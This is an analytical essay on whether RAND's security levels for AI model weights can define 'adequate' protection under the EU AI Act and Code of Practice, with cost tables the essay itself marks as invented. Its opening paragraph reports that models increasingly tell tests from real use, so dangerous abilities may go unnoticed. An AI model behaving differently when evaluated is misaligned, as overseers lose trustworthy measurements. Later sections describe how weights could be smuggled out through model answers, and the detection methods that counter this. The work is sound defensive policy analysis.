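Direct tests of hacking ability would be better evidence, but they are hard to translate into RAND's scores. Testers such as the UK government's AI Security Institute can run a model against simulated targets. If a simulation has no alert defenders, the model may look more dangerous than it would be against a well-guarded company. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could also go unnoticed. The results are still worth considering,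 but because of these problems, a model's success in a test isn't enough by itself to change a 1 to a 3 in RAND's table.

Defenders can use the same AI tools to review code and spot unusual activity. RAND's scores assume a target with widely available protection, so some scores could fall if AI improves that protection. In the short term, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders, at least with software flaws and deception, because an attacker can use a new tool immediately while a company has to test and install its fixes. AI helps much less with breaking into a building or placing a spy on the staff.

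This unevenness is a bigger problem for the scale than a general rise in ability. If every attacker improved equally at everything, RAND could update the scores and keep the same classes. But a lone attacker who can find software flaws as well as an intelligence service, while being no better than an amateur at bribing people, doesn't fit well anywhere on a single scale.

For an official in 2026, a score of 1 given in 2024 is poor evidence that a small group can't exploit a software flaw, but better evidence that the group can't recruit a member of staff.

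### Checking that a company has reached a level

The fourth premise is currently the weakest. RAND calls judging which real systems meet the levels "challenging and even controversial", because systems differ, experts disagree and the field keeps changing. *AI Security Priorities* lists RAND's levels among several frameworks for which companies and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance. It proposes that future standards specify concrete requirements for SL3 to SL5 and how an organisation can show that it meets them.

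Three of the agenda's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits to AI developers, and the agenda discloses that its recommendations could expand the market for those services. This is a reason to be sceptical of how much auditing it recommends. Its claim that verification is lacking is more credible, because two of its contributors, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, also worked on the original RAND report and have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own scale.

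An authority can already check many individual measures. Inspectors can see whether staff need a security key to log in, whether the company keeps a list of every copy of the weights, and whether moving a copy triggers an alert. They can also hire testers to attack the system as a criminal group would. Judging from these results whether the whole system would likely stop OC3 operations is harder, and judging this for OC4 is harder still, because commercial testers don't have an intelligence service's stock of secret software flaws.

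Governments could narrow this gap. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that governments lead test attacks informed by real intelligence, which could come closer to OC4 than anything a private firm offers. It also points to the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at each operating reactor site. Permanent inspectors would notice when a company relaxed its rules between audits, but they would also have access, so a spy might try to recruit them.

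Any method of checking creates an incentive to satisfy the checker. If auditors count completed measures, companies will complete measures, whether or not those matter most for their own systems. The agenda therefore recommends testing how defences work in practice as well as reading their documentation.

It also criticises vague requirements to "adequately protect" weights, which is almost the wording of Article 55, and prefers controls with measurable properties. This criticism is convincing for a technical standard, because an engineer can't build to the word "adequate". It is less convincing for a law, because a statute that listed today's controls would be hard to change when attackers found a way around them. The EU usually puts a general duty in the law and the details in a standard, but for model weights it so far has only the duty and the Code.

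### Attacker tiers in existing law and standards

EU law has ranked attackers since 2019, although a lawyer might object that this is a job for security analysts and that a legal duty shouldn't depend on the skills of an unknown thief. The Cybersecurity Act allows the EU to set up certification schemes for digital products, services and processes, and Article 52 provides three "assurance levels" for them. Two of these levels refer to attackers' skills and resources.

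| Assurance level | What the evaluation aims to minimise | Minimum checks | Who can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks of incidents and cyberattacks | Review of technical documents | An accredited body; a scheme may also let the provider assess itself |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attacks by actors with limited skills and resources | Search for publicly known flaws; tests that security functions work | Normally an accredited body |
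| High | State-of-the-art attacks by actors with significant skills and resources | The same search and tests, with functions at the state of the art; attacks by skilled testers | A national authority, or a body with its approval or delegation |

Unlike RAND's scale, the Act also includes a rule for choosing the level. The level must match the risk of the product's intended use, based on the probability and impact of an incident. The Act therefore defines each level in terms of an attacker but uses risk to decide which level applies. Separating these two steps in the same way would fix much of the argument about adequacy.

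A certificate under the Act also expires after a fixed period, and its holder must report any flaws discovered later that might affect compliance. National authorities can demand information, audit the holder, enter its premises, withdraw certain certificates and impose penalties. Other countries' authorities and the Commission review each national authority's work at least every five years. RAND's levels have no required tests, issuer or expiry date, so a company can announce that it has reached SL3 without anyone being responsible for confirming it.

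RAND's scale is much better at distinguishing between attackers, because the Act never defines "limited" or "significant" skills and resources. A criminal group with ten people and $1 million could fall under "high", and so could a state operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion. This may not matter much for a smart card, but for model weights it is the difference between SL3 and SL5. Neither the Act nor RAND's scale gives a success rate, so both leave open how often protection may fail.

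Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Act uses wording very close to the AI Act's, requiring the Commission to assess regularly whether to make a certification scheme mandatory "to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity". EU legislators therefore accepted tiered certification as a way to pursue adequacy. But certification is voluntary unless EU or national law says otherwise, and the Commission must first consider the costs to providers and users, the interests of small companies, and the views of those affected. This is some reason to doubt that the AI Office could make SL3 compulsory merely by interpreting the word "adequate".

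On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Act with a text that would keep a certification framework and set new rules for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The levels seem likely to remain. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that the proposal keeps "basic", "substantial" and "high" and still ties them to the risk of the intended use. *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, also mentions certificates at the level "high". Industry was still lobbying over the revision in July.

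Technical standards offer more detailed models. The EU's certification scheme for digital products relies on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, according to the copy of the scheme on Glama. Evaluators who find a possible attack estimate the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would need, then convert these estimates into points and add them up. The total shows how capable an attacker would have to be, and the product fails if an attacker at or below the level it is claimed to resist could succeed.

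Several of these factors resemble the resources in RAND's classes, but evaluators apply them to an attack on the actual product, whereas RAND's experts scored attacks on an imaginary average company. Evaluating AI companies in a similar way could give a security level a much firmer basis, although evaluating a whole company, with its staff, buildings and suppliers, takes far more work than evaluating a smart card.

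IEC 62443 is closer to RAND's approach. It is a family of standards for industrial control systems, such as those in factories and power plants, and RAND cites it as an example of a framework that gains clarity by covering a narrow type of system. IEC 62443 has four security levels, which range from protection against casual or accidental violations to protection against sophisticated, highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. It also distinguishes between the level an operator is aiming for, the level its equipment can support, and the level the installed system achieves.

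These distinctions would be useful for AI companies. A provider that says "we are SL3" may mean that SL3 is its goal, that it has bought equipment suitable for SL3, or that its system actually stops OC3 operations. Under the Code, the first would be a Security Goal. Only the last comes close to the "level of cybersecurity protection" that Article 55 requires. IEC 62443 also allows different levels for different security functions, so an operator can report strong access control and weak monitoring separately instead of combining them in a single number.

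### Four legal uses of a level

The question of whether a security level can "decide" adequacy is too general, because a level can have several kinds of legal effect. The table lists four of them.

| Use | If the provider meets the level | If it does not | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding minimum | It satisfies this requirement but may need to do more | It breaks the law | No, this needs a new binding rule |
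| Presumption of compliance | The authority starts by assuming compliance | It can still prove adequacy in another way | No, this needs a harmonised standard or similar legal basis |
| Evidence | This counts in its favour | This counts against it | Yes |
| Vocabulary for a stated goal | It has achieved its own aim | It has missed its own aim | Yes |

A binding minimum would be the clearest option for everyone. Providers would know what to build, and none could save money by protecting its models less than its competitors do. But the drafters of the minimum would have to choose between a benchmark and a definition. Inspectors could check a benchmark fairly easily, but it would become outdated and encourage box-ticking. A definition would stay current for longer, but nobody could confidently check whether a provider met it at the higher levels.

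SL1 and SL2 would be the easiest levels to turn into law, since experts agree on their benchmarks and most of the measures are familiar. But the Code already expects its signatories to guard against stronger attackers than those levels cover. A legal minimum at SL2 would have some value because it would bind providers that haven't signed the Code, but it would not settle whether a very dangerous model is adequately protected.

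A presumption of compliance is more flexible, because a provider with unusual systems can comply in another way. A harmonised standard could include attacker-based levels and create such a presumption. Under Article 54 of the Cybersecurity Act, a certificate can also support a presumption of conformity with another EU law if that law allows it. The AI Act allows this for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, but it has no matching provision for systemic-risk models.

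Companies like presumptions as long as they remain optional. BusinessEurope's *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026), a position paper from an industry lobby group, argues that certification should be "sufficient to demonstrate compliance" but should not become mandatory in practice under pressure from authorities. These aims are difficult to combine, because if a certificate reliably satisfies the authorities and every alternative means a long argument with them, most companies will get the certificate. This is especially likely under Article 55, where losing the argument could cost 3% of worldwide turnover.

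Presumptions pose a different risk to the public. If the level is too low or out of date, a provider can cite it to defend inadequate protection, and the AI Office has to show why compliance with an official standard wasn't enough. A presumption therefore needs the features of certificates that RAND's levels lack, above all required tests and an expiry date.

Using a level as evidence requires no new law. It fits how the Court reviews security, since the Court treats no expert's report as conclusive. A provider could submit an independent finding that it meets SL3, and the AI Office could give it more or less weight depending on who carried out the assessment, how recent it was, and whether the assessors tested the defences. The drawback is that a provider can't know in advance how much its evidence will count.

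The most modest use of security levels is as a vocabulary for stating security goals, and it is also the easiest to defend. A provider that writes "SL3 for all copies of the weights, and SL4 for copies in storage" tells the AI Office far more than one that promises "industry-leading security". RAND's disclaimers don't rule out this use, since one of RAND's purposes was to give companies and policymakers a common language. But stating a goal this way doesn't show that the goal is high enough or that the provider has reached it.

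It is therefore sound to use the levels now as evidence and as vocabulary. Using them to support a presumption of adequate protection could become sound if a standard supplied the missing tests. A binding minimum at SL3 or above would currently depend on judgements that neither RAND nor the AI Office can verify well enough to justify punishing a company that falls short.

### Two thefts from a provider at SL3

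Suppose an independent assessor has recently found that a provider meets SL3. A foreign intelligence service then steals the provider's weights in a year-long operation involving about 100 people, a scale typical of OC4.

The theft is not very surprising, because SL3 isn't meant to stop such an operation. If SL3 were a binding minimum, the provider would have met it. If SL3 created a presumption of adequacy, the AI Office would have to show that this model needed more protection. If the level is only evidence, it explains why the defences failed but doesn't show whether they should have been stronger. That depends on how dangerous the model was, whether the provider had reason to expect a state attack, and whether better protection was available. If the provider had ignored a warning from a security agency, that would matter far more than the SL3 assessment.

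Part of the case could depend on what a signatory of the Code wrote in its Security Goal. If the signatory expected intelligence services to attack but named only criminals and insiders, it breached Measure 6.1, regardless of its security level. If it named intelligence services but stayed at SL3, the AI Office would ask how it had hoped to achieve its goal at that level.

Now suppose that the thief is a senior researcher acting alone. This theft does cast doubt on the assessment, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. Suppose, for illustration, with invented numbers, that an official was 80% confident before the theft that the provider was at SL3. The official thinks an insider's attempt would succeed 10% of the time at SL3 and 50% of the time below it. After learning that an attempt has succeeded, the official should be only about 44% confident. If an intelligence service's attempt would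 succeed 60% of the time at SL3 and 80% of the time below it, the theft by the intelligence service would lower the official's confidence only from 80% to 75%.

So the insider's theft is fairly strong evidence against the provider, but it isn't proof. How the theft happened would matter more than the level. If the researcher copied the weights from a forgotten backup that set off no alerts, the provider failed at something SL3 plainly requires, and the assessor missed it. But if the researcher spent months defeating several well-designed controls, the provider was unlucky in a way that the word "likely" allows for. The provider might pass a checklist used as a binding minimum in both cases, if the checklist left out the backup. The Court's approach would distinguish the two cases, because it considers how the measures worked in practice.

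The two cases can also overlap. If the researcher turns out to have worked for the intelligence service all along, the provider will describe the theft as a state operation, which is beyond SL3, and the AI Office will describe it as an insider threat, which SL3 covers. Both descriptions are accurate. The AI Office needs to find out how the researcher got the weights out and whether a provider with this model should have been able to prevent it.

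## Matching the level to the danger of the model

The harm from stealing a systemic-risk model could range from minor to catastrophic, so it would be odd for the AI Office to expect the same protection for every such model. The principle of proportionality limits how much protection the Office may demand for each.

### Testing one step at a time

Under this principle, a burden must be suitable for its aim, necessary, and not excessive. "Necessary" means no lighter burden would achieve the aim equally well. Teichmann links the principle to the EU Treaties, which don't allow legislation to go further than its objectives require.

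A provider at SL3 has already paid for that level, so the test is most useful when applied to the move to SL4. Requiring SL4 is suitable if it makes someone who would want this particular model less likely to steal it. Some of RAND's experts would doubt that it does, because they thought either that SL3 was already enough or that nothing could stop the strongest states.

Whether SL4 is necessary depends on the alternatives. A provider might get most of the benefit from a few SL4 measures, or from keeping fewer copies of the weights. It might also make a theft less harmful by filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

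Whether the step is excessive depends mainly on the harm a stolen copy could do and on the attackers likely to want it. Let p₃ and p₄ be the chances that one kind of attacker steals the weights within a year at SL3 and at SL4. Let L be the loss to the public if that attacker has them. The step is worth its extra cost if

(p₃ − p₄) × L, added up over all kinds of attacker, exceeds that cost.

Each kind of attacker needs a separate entry because the harm from stolen weights depends on who steals them. A government with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that teaches novices, but a criminal who posts the same model online makes it available to novices everywhere.

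An official could also give safety more weight in the comparison. Safety regulators often require operators to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). As Teichmann explains, this means reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. He finds the same reasoning in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. If it also applied to Article 55, the AI Office could require a measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

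### The Code's tiers, staging and safety margin

Recital (c) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls for measures proportionate to the systemic risks, citing Article 56(2)(d) of the AI Act. The recital doesn't mention the cost to the provider. Small companies may submit less detailed Model Reports, but Commitment 6 makes no similar exception for security, so a start-up with a dangerous model can't use its size to justify weaker protection.

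The Code's main tool for matching protection to danger is the "systemic risk tier". Signatories must define tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must describe capabilities the model does not yet have. Each signatory's safety framework must outline the security measures each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

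Every signatory should already have a plan that matches protection to danger. The plan doesn't have to use RAND's levels, but it could easily require SL3 at one tier of danger and SL4 at the next.

Measure 6.2 lets signatories stage their security measures as a model's capabilities grow. This makes sense early in training, when the model can do little and isn't worth stealing. But a model can gain dangerous abilities within one training run, while some security measures take up to a year to install. A company that waits for a test result before it starts building will be late, so it should schedule its security work by the capabilities it forecasts. The AI Office can check that schedule against the estimates in the company's framework.

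Under Measure 4.1, providers must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss what a model can do, and defences that attackers get around. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size. For security levels, it would be sensible to treat a model just below a tier as though it had reached that tier, and to assume that the protection works less well than the provider claims.

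Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, before the Code existed. It applied its ASL-3 Standard, a package of safeguards for more dangerous models, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it hadn't determined that the model needed these safeguards but couldn't rule out that it did.

### The exemption for models behind the open frontier

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption exists because a thief has little to gain from stealing a model when a better one is freely available.

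The exemption is less clear when a model is weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous field. Suppose a company's model is worse than the best open model at mathematics, programming and translation but better at designing viruses. Its theft would still matter a great deal. The Code's rule that signatories interpret its measures in light of systemic risk favours denying the exemption in this case.

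The Code sets much stricter conditions elsewhere. It relieves signatories of some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, but only if the model doesn't score higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. Signatories must also allow for errors in the comparison. Commitment 6 sets no such conditions for exempting a model, although a mistake could leave a dangerous model without a Security Goal.

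An exempt provider still has to comply with Article 55, because following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. In most cases, though, modest protection would be adequate for a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

### The shrinking lead of closed models

Open models are catching up quickly, which could make the exemption important. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is a rough estimate based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April, scored about 152 on the index (uncertainty range 148 to 159). The closed GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored about 158 (155 to 166).

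The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

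A short lead leaves less time for a theft to do extra harm. If ten independent attempts a year add up to a 40% chance of at least one theft, the chance over four months is only about 16%. If, after four months, open models could do everything a closed model could, its provider could then claim the exemption. A year of building work to protect one such model would be hard to justify.

But a provider usually has a newer model by then, and the same defences protect that one too. The cost of a higher level should therefore be spread over a series of models. Attackers can also plan for later models. An OC4 operation takes about a year, so its planners almost certainly want access that will let them copy whichever model is best when they succeed, rather than the weights that exist on the day they start.

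The argument from open models' lag behind closed ones is weakest for the most dangerous capabilities. Epoch's figure is an average over general ability, and AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other fields. An open model that matches last winter's best closed model at programming may be far behind it in biology, especially if its developers removed dangerous material from the training data.

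AISI also warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A model that has just made such a jump is the most worth stealing, and past averages are little help in estimating how long its lead will last.

Even an accurate four-month estimate can support more protection instead of less. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. A theft on the day of release would remove that time for anyone the thief attacks. When the lag was ten months, a theft after six months still left defenders with six months of preparation. With a four-month lag, they get at most four months, and only if the provider protects the weights throughout.

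For these reasons, an official should lower the required level only when tests show that an open model matches the closed one in the capability that makes it dangerous, not just because four months have passed.

### How developers pair danger with security

Developers have their own policies for raising security as models become more capable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Version 3.1, from April, added "tracked" levels for significant risks that appear earlier.

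According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version also raises the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. SL3 and the Code's minimum cover roughly the same attackers, so "2+" may be closer to SL3 than its name suggests. Whether it reaches SL3 depends on how well the added measures work.

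Google DeepMind can accept a model whose security is below the recommended level if it judges that security "adequate" for another reason, for example because it matches the security that others apply to similar models.

This comparison has some logic. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, each with a 10% chance of theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 41%. If one company cuts its risk to 2%, that chance falls only to about 36%. If all five do so, it falls to about 10%. Google DeepMind similarly writes that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant companies adopt them.

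The figures support a common rule for all five companies, but they don't show that a company does enough by matching the others. If each company waits for the others to act, the risk stays at 41%.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with the same problem by separating what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table lists the parts most relevant to weight security.

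| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
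| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and close monitoring of internal AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4 |

The recommendation in the first row is lower than the Code's minimum. Opportunistic thieves are closest to RAND's OC2, but every signatory's Security Goal must cover a team of ten professionals. Anthropic's own plan is stronger than its recommendation, because the company designed its ASL-3 security measures to protect weights against non-state attackers in general.

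In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. The Code's definition of insider threats includes senior managers and senior researchers, some of whom would surely count as sophisticated. If that exclusion still applies, meeting ASL-3 wouldn't be enough to show that Anthropic meets its Security Goal under the Code.

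For the two more dangerous rows, Anthropic makes the required level depend partly on politics. Developers would need to defend against the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, but parties to the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats. If rival powers signed a treaty and kept to it, the same model could need a lower level. An EU official would need strong evidence that they were complying before accepting less protection.

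OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. Like the others, they rank what a model can do, so an official would still have to ask which attackers the matching security is meant to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that most of the twelve developers it covers, including OpenAI, check test results against thresholds to decide when stronger safeguards are due.

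Independent reviewers have criticized these policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

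Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, nobody outside the company can check whether pairing a capability with SL2+ or ASL-3 is strict enough. They also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards slip across the industry.

The scores predate the current Google DeepMind and Anthropic policies. They also measure whether a document contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it.

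### Three models at SL3 and SL4

Three imagined models show how the test works. The first is less capable than the best open model in every respect. The second can help novices make a biological weapon, which no open model can do. The third is among the best hackers in the world, and at least one foreign government wants it.

The figures in the table are invented. They cover one year and assume that SL4 costs €100 million more than SL3. For the second model, a theft by criminals has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that does €1 trillion of damage, so the expected loss is €10 billion. A state would try to keep the weights to itself, but there is a 5% chance that they would escape its control, so the expected loss from its theft is 5% of that amount, or €500 million.

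| | Behind the open frontier | Biological weapons | Top-level hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if criminals steal it | €5 million | €10 billion | €1 billion |
| Loss if a state steals it | €5 million | €500 million | €5 billion |
| Chance of theft by criminals, SL3 → SL4 | 5% → 2% | 5% → 2% | 5% → 2% |
| Chance of theft by a state, SL3 → SL4 | 5% → 2% | 20% → 10% | 60% → 20% |
| Expected loss that SL4 avoids | €0.3 million | €350 million | €2.03 billion |
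| Extra cost of SL4 | €100 million | €100 million | €100 million |

SL4 is excessive for the first model, because the harm from a theft would have to be more than 300 times larger to justify the cost of moving up to SL4. This result depends on the comparison with open models. If the model turned out to be better than any open model at something dangerous, the €5 million figure would be meaningless.

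SL4 passes for the second model, but this depends on the assumption that a theft has a 1% chance of leading to an attack, which nobody can check. If the chance were 0.1%, SL4 would avoid an expected loss of only €35 million. The break-even point is just under 0.3%. An official who thought 0.1% and 1% equally likely should still favour SL4, because the average is 0.55% and the expected benefit is about €190 million. When a risk is this uncertain, the higher estimate has most of the influence on the result, which is one reason to take the Code's safety margin seriously.

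Most of SL4's benefit for this model comes from stopping criminals, even though RAND designed that level with intelligence services in mind. The reduction in theft by criminals accounts for €300 million of the €350 million. If SL4 were no better than SL3 against criminals, it would avoid only €50 million and fail the test.

A cheaper option might do nearly as well as full SL4. Suppose that one SL4 measure, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, would cut the criminals' chance of stealing the weights to 2% at a cost of €20 million. The rest of SL4 would avoid another €50 million in expected harm but cost another €80 million. On these figures, full SL4 would not be necessary, although it looked well worth the cost when the only alternative was SL3. Officials will miss options like this if they treat each level as an indivisible package.

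The result for the third model is the most robust. SL4 would be worth €100 million if it reduced the state's chance of success by only 1.4 percentage points. With the full 40-point reduction, it would be worth that much even if a theft by the state cost the public only €175 million. The result therefore holds despite large errors in most of the figures, but it would not hold if SL4 made no difference to a state's chance of success.

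A very determined state might run an OC5 operation, which SL4 isn't meant to stop. If SL4 cut the operation's chance of success only from 90% to 80%, it would still avoid about €530 million in expected losses. SL4 would therefore be a proportionate requirement, even though the model would still very likely be stolen.

Passing the proportionality test therefore doesn't make protection adequate. The test compares one level with the next, while Commitment 6 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Even with the table's more optimistic figures, the third model has an expected loss of about €1 billion a year at SL4. If that isn't acceptable, a signatory can't proceed under Measure 4.2 until it has reduced the risk further, by improving security or making the model less dangerous.

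The extra cost could also change the results. If it were €500 million a year, SL4 would fail for the second model but still pass for the third.

### One level for every model

Some of the difficulty would disappear if the AI Office expected the same security level from every provider of a systemic-risk model. Nobody would have to guess the chance of a biological attack to within a fraction of a per cent, and a company couldn't save money by describing its model as harmless. Protection would also be in place before anyone discovered that a model was dangerous, which matters because tests can miss abilities and security takes months to build.

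A uniform security level would also help with the problem of competitors. In the five-company example, the risk fell substantially only when all five improved their security. It would assure each company that its rivals were paying for the same protection.

A company often keeps several models on the same systems and has the same staff look after them. If one model has weak protection, an attacker may be able to use it to reach the others. Extending SL4 to an unimportant model may also cost very little once the company has built SL4 for an important one.

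It is hard to choose one level for all three imagined models. Requiring SL4 for all of them would cost €300 million and avoid a loss of about €2.4 billion, but €100 million of that would go on the first model and avoid a loss of only €300,000. If a separate company owned that model, it would have a strong objection under Article 56(2)(d). Requiring SL3 for all three would spare that company the cost of SL4, but it would leave the third model with a 60% chance of theft by a state.

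The argument about competitors also supports something narrower than a single level for every company. The companies in that example had equally dangerous models, so they need the same requirement, but a company whose model is less capable than one anyone can download for free doesn't need to meet it. The practical argument is mostly about models kept on the same system, and an official can deal with it by requiring every system to meet the level of the most dangerous model it holds.

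A better arrangement is a common minimum with a few higher steps, each tied to a measurable capability. The minimum would avoid arguments about ordinary systemic-risk models, and the steps would reserve the most expensive protection for models that need it. The Code already has most of the parts: a minimum set of attackers in Measure 6.1, tiers based on capabilities, and an exemption for models that add nothing beyond what open models offer. But each company defines its own tiers and the protection each one requires, so two companies can protect equally dangerous models at different levels.

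## What the two highest levels cost and whether they can be reached

The comparison of SL3 and SL4 for three hypothetical models used an invented cost and assumed that any provider willing to pay could reach SL4. Little published evidence exists on the real cost. Money alone may not be enough to reach SL5, because some of the necessary equipment does not exist yet and governments control some of the rest.

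### Working under SL4 and SL5

SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop intelligence services. Every program, connection, employee and supplier gives an attacker a possible way in, so the company's main defense is to remove as many as it can, until people can check what remains thoroughly and often by hand. RAND expects this to reduce productivity, convenience and efficiency significantly more than the lower levels do.

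At SL4, an employee might work on a device about as limited as a Chromebook, a simple laptop built around a web browser. The device runs only approved programs, and the company has had the code in its hardware audited. At SL5, engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a service outage. If staff lose an encryption key, nobody can recover it, because an attacker could also use any recovery method.

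*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole site built this way. Its network has no connection to the outside world. Computers on that network can read the weights only inside "weight enclaves", each of which stays within a single facility. An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers and their AI models can run unreviewed experiments in confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network.

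The rooms have radio shielding and no windows, unless safety rules require them. Phones, cameras and microphones stay outside. At least two people with the highest of five internal clearances must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else, including repair technicians. The company interviews both candidates for the top two clearances and their referees, and repeats its checks on holders of the highest clearance every 13 months.

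Suppliers face similar scrutiny. The company extends its security requirements to its suppliers' subcontractors and inspects critical components with X-rays and electrical tests, because someone who tampers with a chip during manufacture could bypass every other defence.

The chips are a harder problem. RAND's experts thought in 2024 that confidential computing, which protects the weights while a processor uses them, was not ready for everyday use. NVIDIA now offers it and claims that it lets a developer run a model on a customer's premises while keeping exclusive control of the weights. But Thiergart and colleagues identify two gaps in the company's Blackwell chips. Their memory protection relies on a separate general-purpose processor, and commercial products of this kind are not designed to resist physical attacks. A provider can therefore buy much of what RAND asks for at SL4, which calls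 for confidential computing "when available", but cannot yet buy the chips that SL5 needs.

### Slowing down a theft

Because the weights are so large, a company can protect them by limiting how much data leaves the system. In RAND's example, approved researchers hold at most 50 accounts, each of which may take out one gigabyte a month. A thief with one account would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. A thief who controlled all 50 would need 20 months.

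RAND advises companies to assume that the model is effectively at least ten times smaller, because a thief could store each weight less precisely, or take only part of the model, and still have something useful. On that assumption, the single account needs about eight years and the 50 accounts need two months.

SL3 can already include limits on outgoing data, and SL4 enforces them in hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical cap on the data leaving every weight enclave, because it works even against an undetected intruder. This approach relies on the weights being much larger than anything the enclave needs to send out.

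That assumption can fail for a popular public service. A model that sends 100 million two-kilobyte answers a day sends out 200 gigabytes, so an attacker who could replace all the answers with pieces of a two-terabyte model could steal the whole model in ten days. A cap low enough to prevent this would also prevent customers from using the service. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits, which restrict a busy chatbot much more than a research team.

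*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes instead to check whether the answers leaving a server are ones the model would have produced. This limits how much of the weights an attacker can hide in each ordinary answer. The aim is to make a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, which the paper presents as a step from SL3 to SL4. The other SL4 measures are still needed, since a bribed engineer could copy the weights to a hard drive without sending them through the model's answers.

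### From "currently not possible" to a draft standard

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place. It believed that ordinary products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But RAND left out measures that would require novel research or might prove unworkable, so it was describing SL5 as not yet built rather than impossible to build.

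*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written later by that report's lead author, Sella Nevo, proposes building them through a national programme that the White House would coordinate over two to three years. Military researchers would develop ways to harden software and prove it correct. Government agencies would share anti-tampering technology, some of which the United States has so far kept to itself. For data centres, Nevo recommends a feasibility study, then small prototypes for running models but not training them, then full-scale sites. The government would own the sites and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories.

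The aim is to have SL5 available in case it becomes necessary. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the SL5 Standard, wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its technical group has about 100 members. The standard's acknowledgements include security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

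Version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chains. It adapts a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. The draft deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a company that completed all 43 controls would still not be at SL5. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop on AI data centres that included talks on this standard and on a RAND standard for SL3.

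The standard leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time, whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state, and whether private vetting can ever be good enough. It also requires companies to screen all incoming data for content designed to corrupt a model, but acknowledges that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers, so a company can currently meet this requirement without being protected from them.

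RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, is more optimistic. It presents a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models, and concludes that companies and governments can build them today with proven technology. The design includes data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. Comer and Young's *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) recommends that engineers protecting a data centre against states first decide which losses the site must avoid and base the design on that decision, instead of starting from a list of threats and controls.

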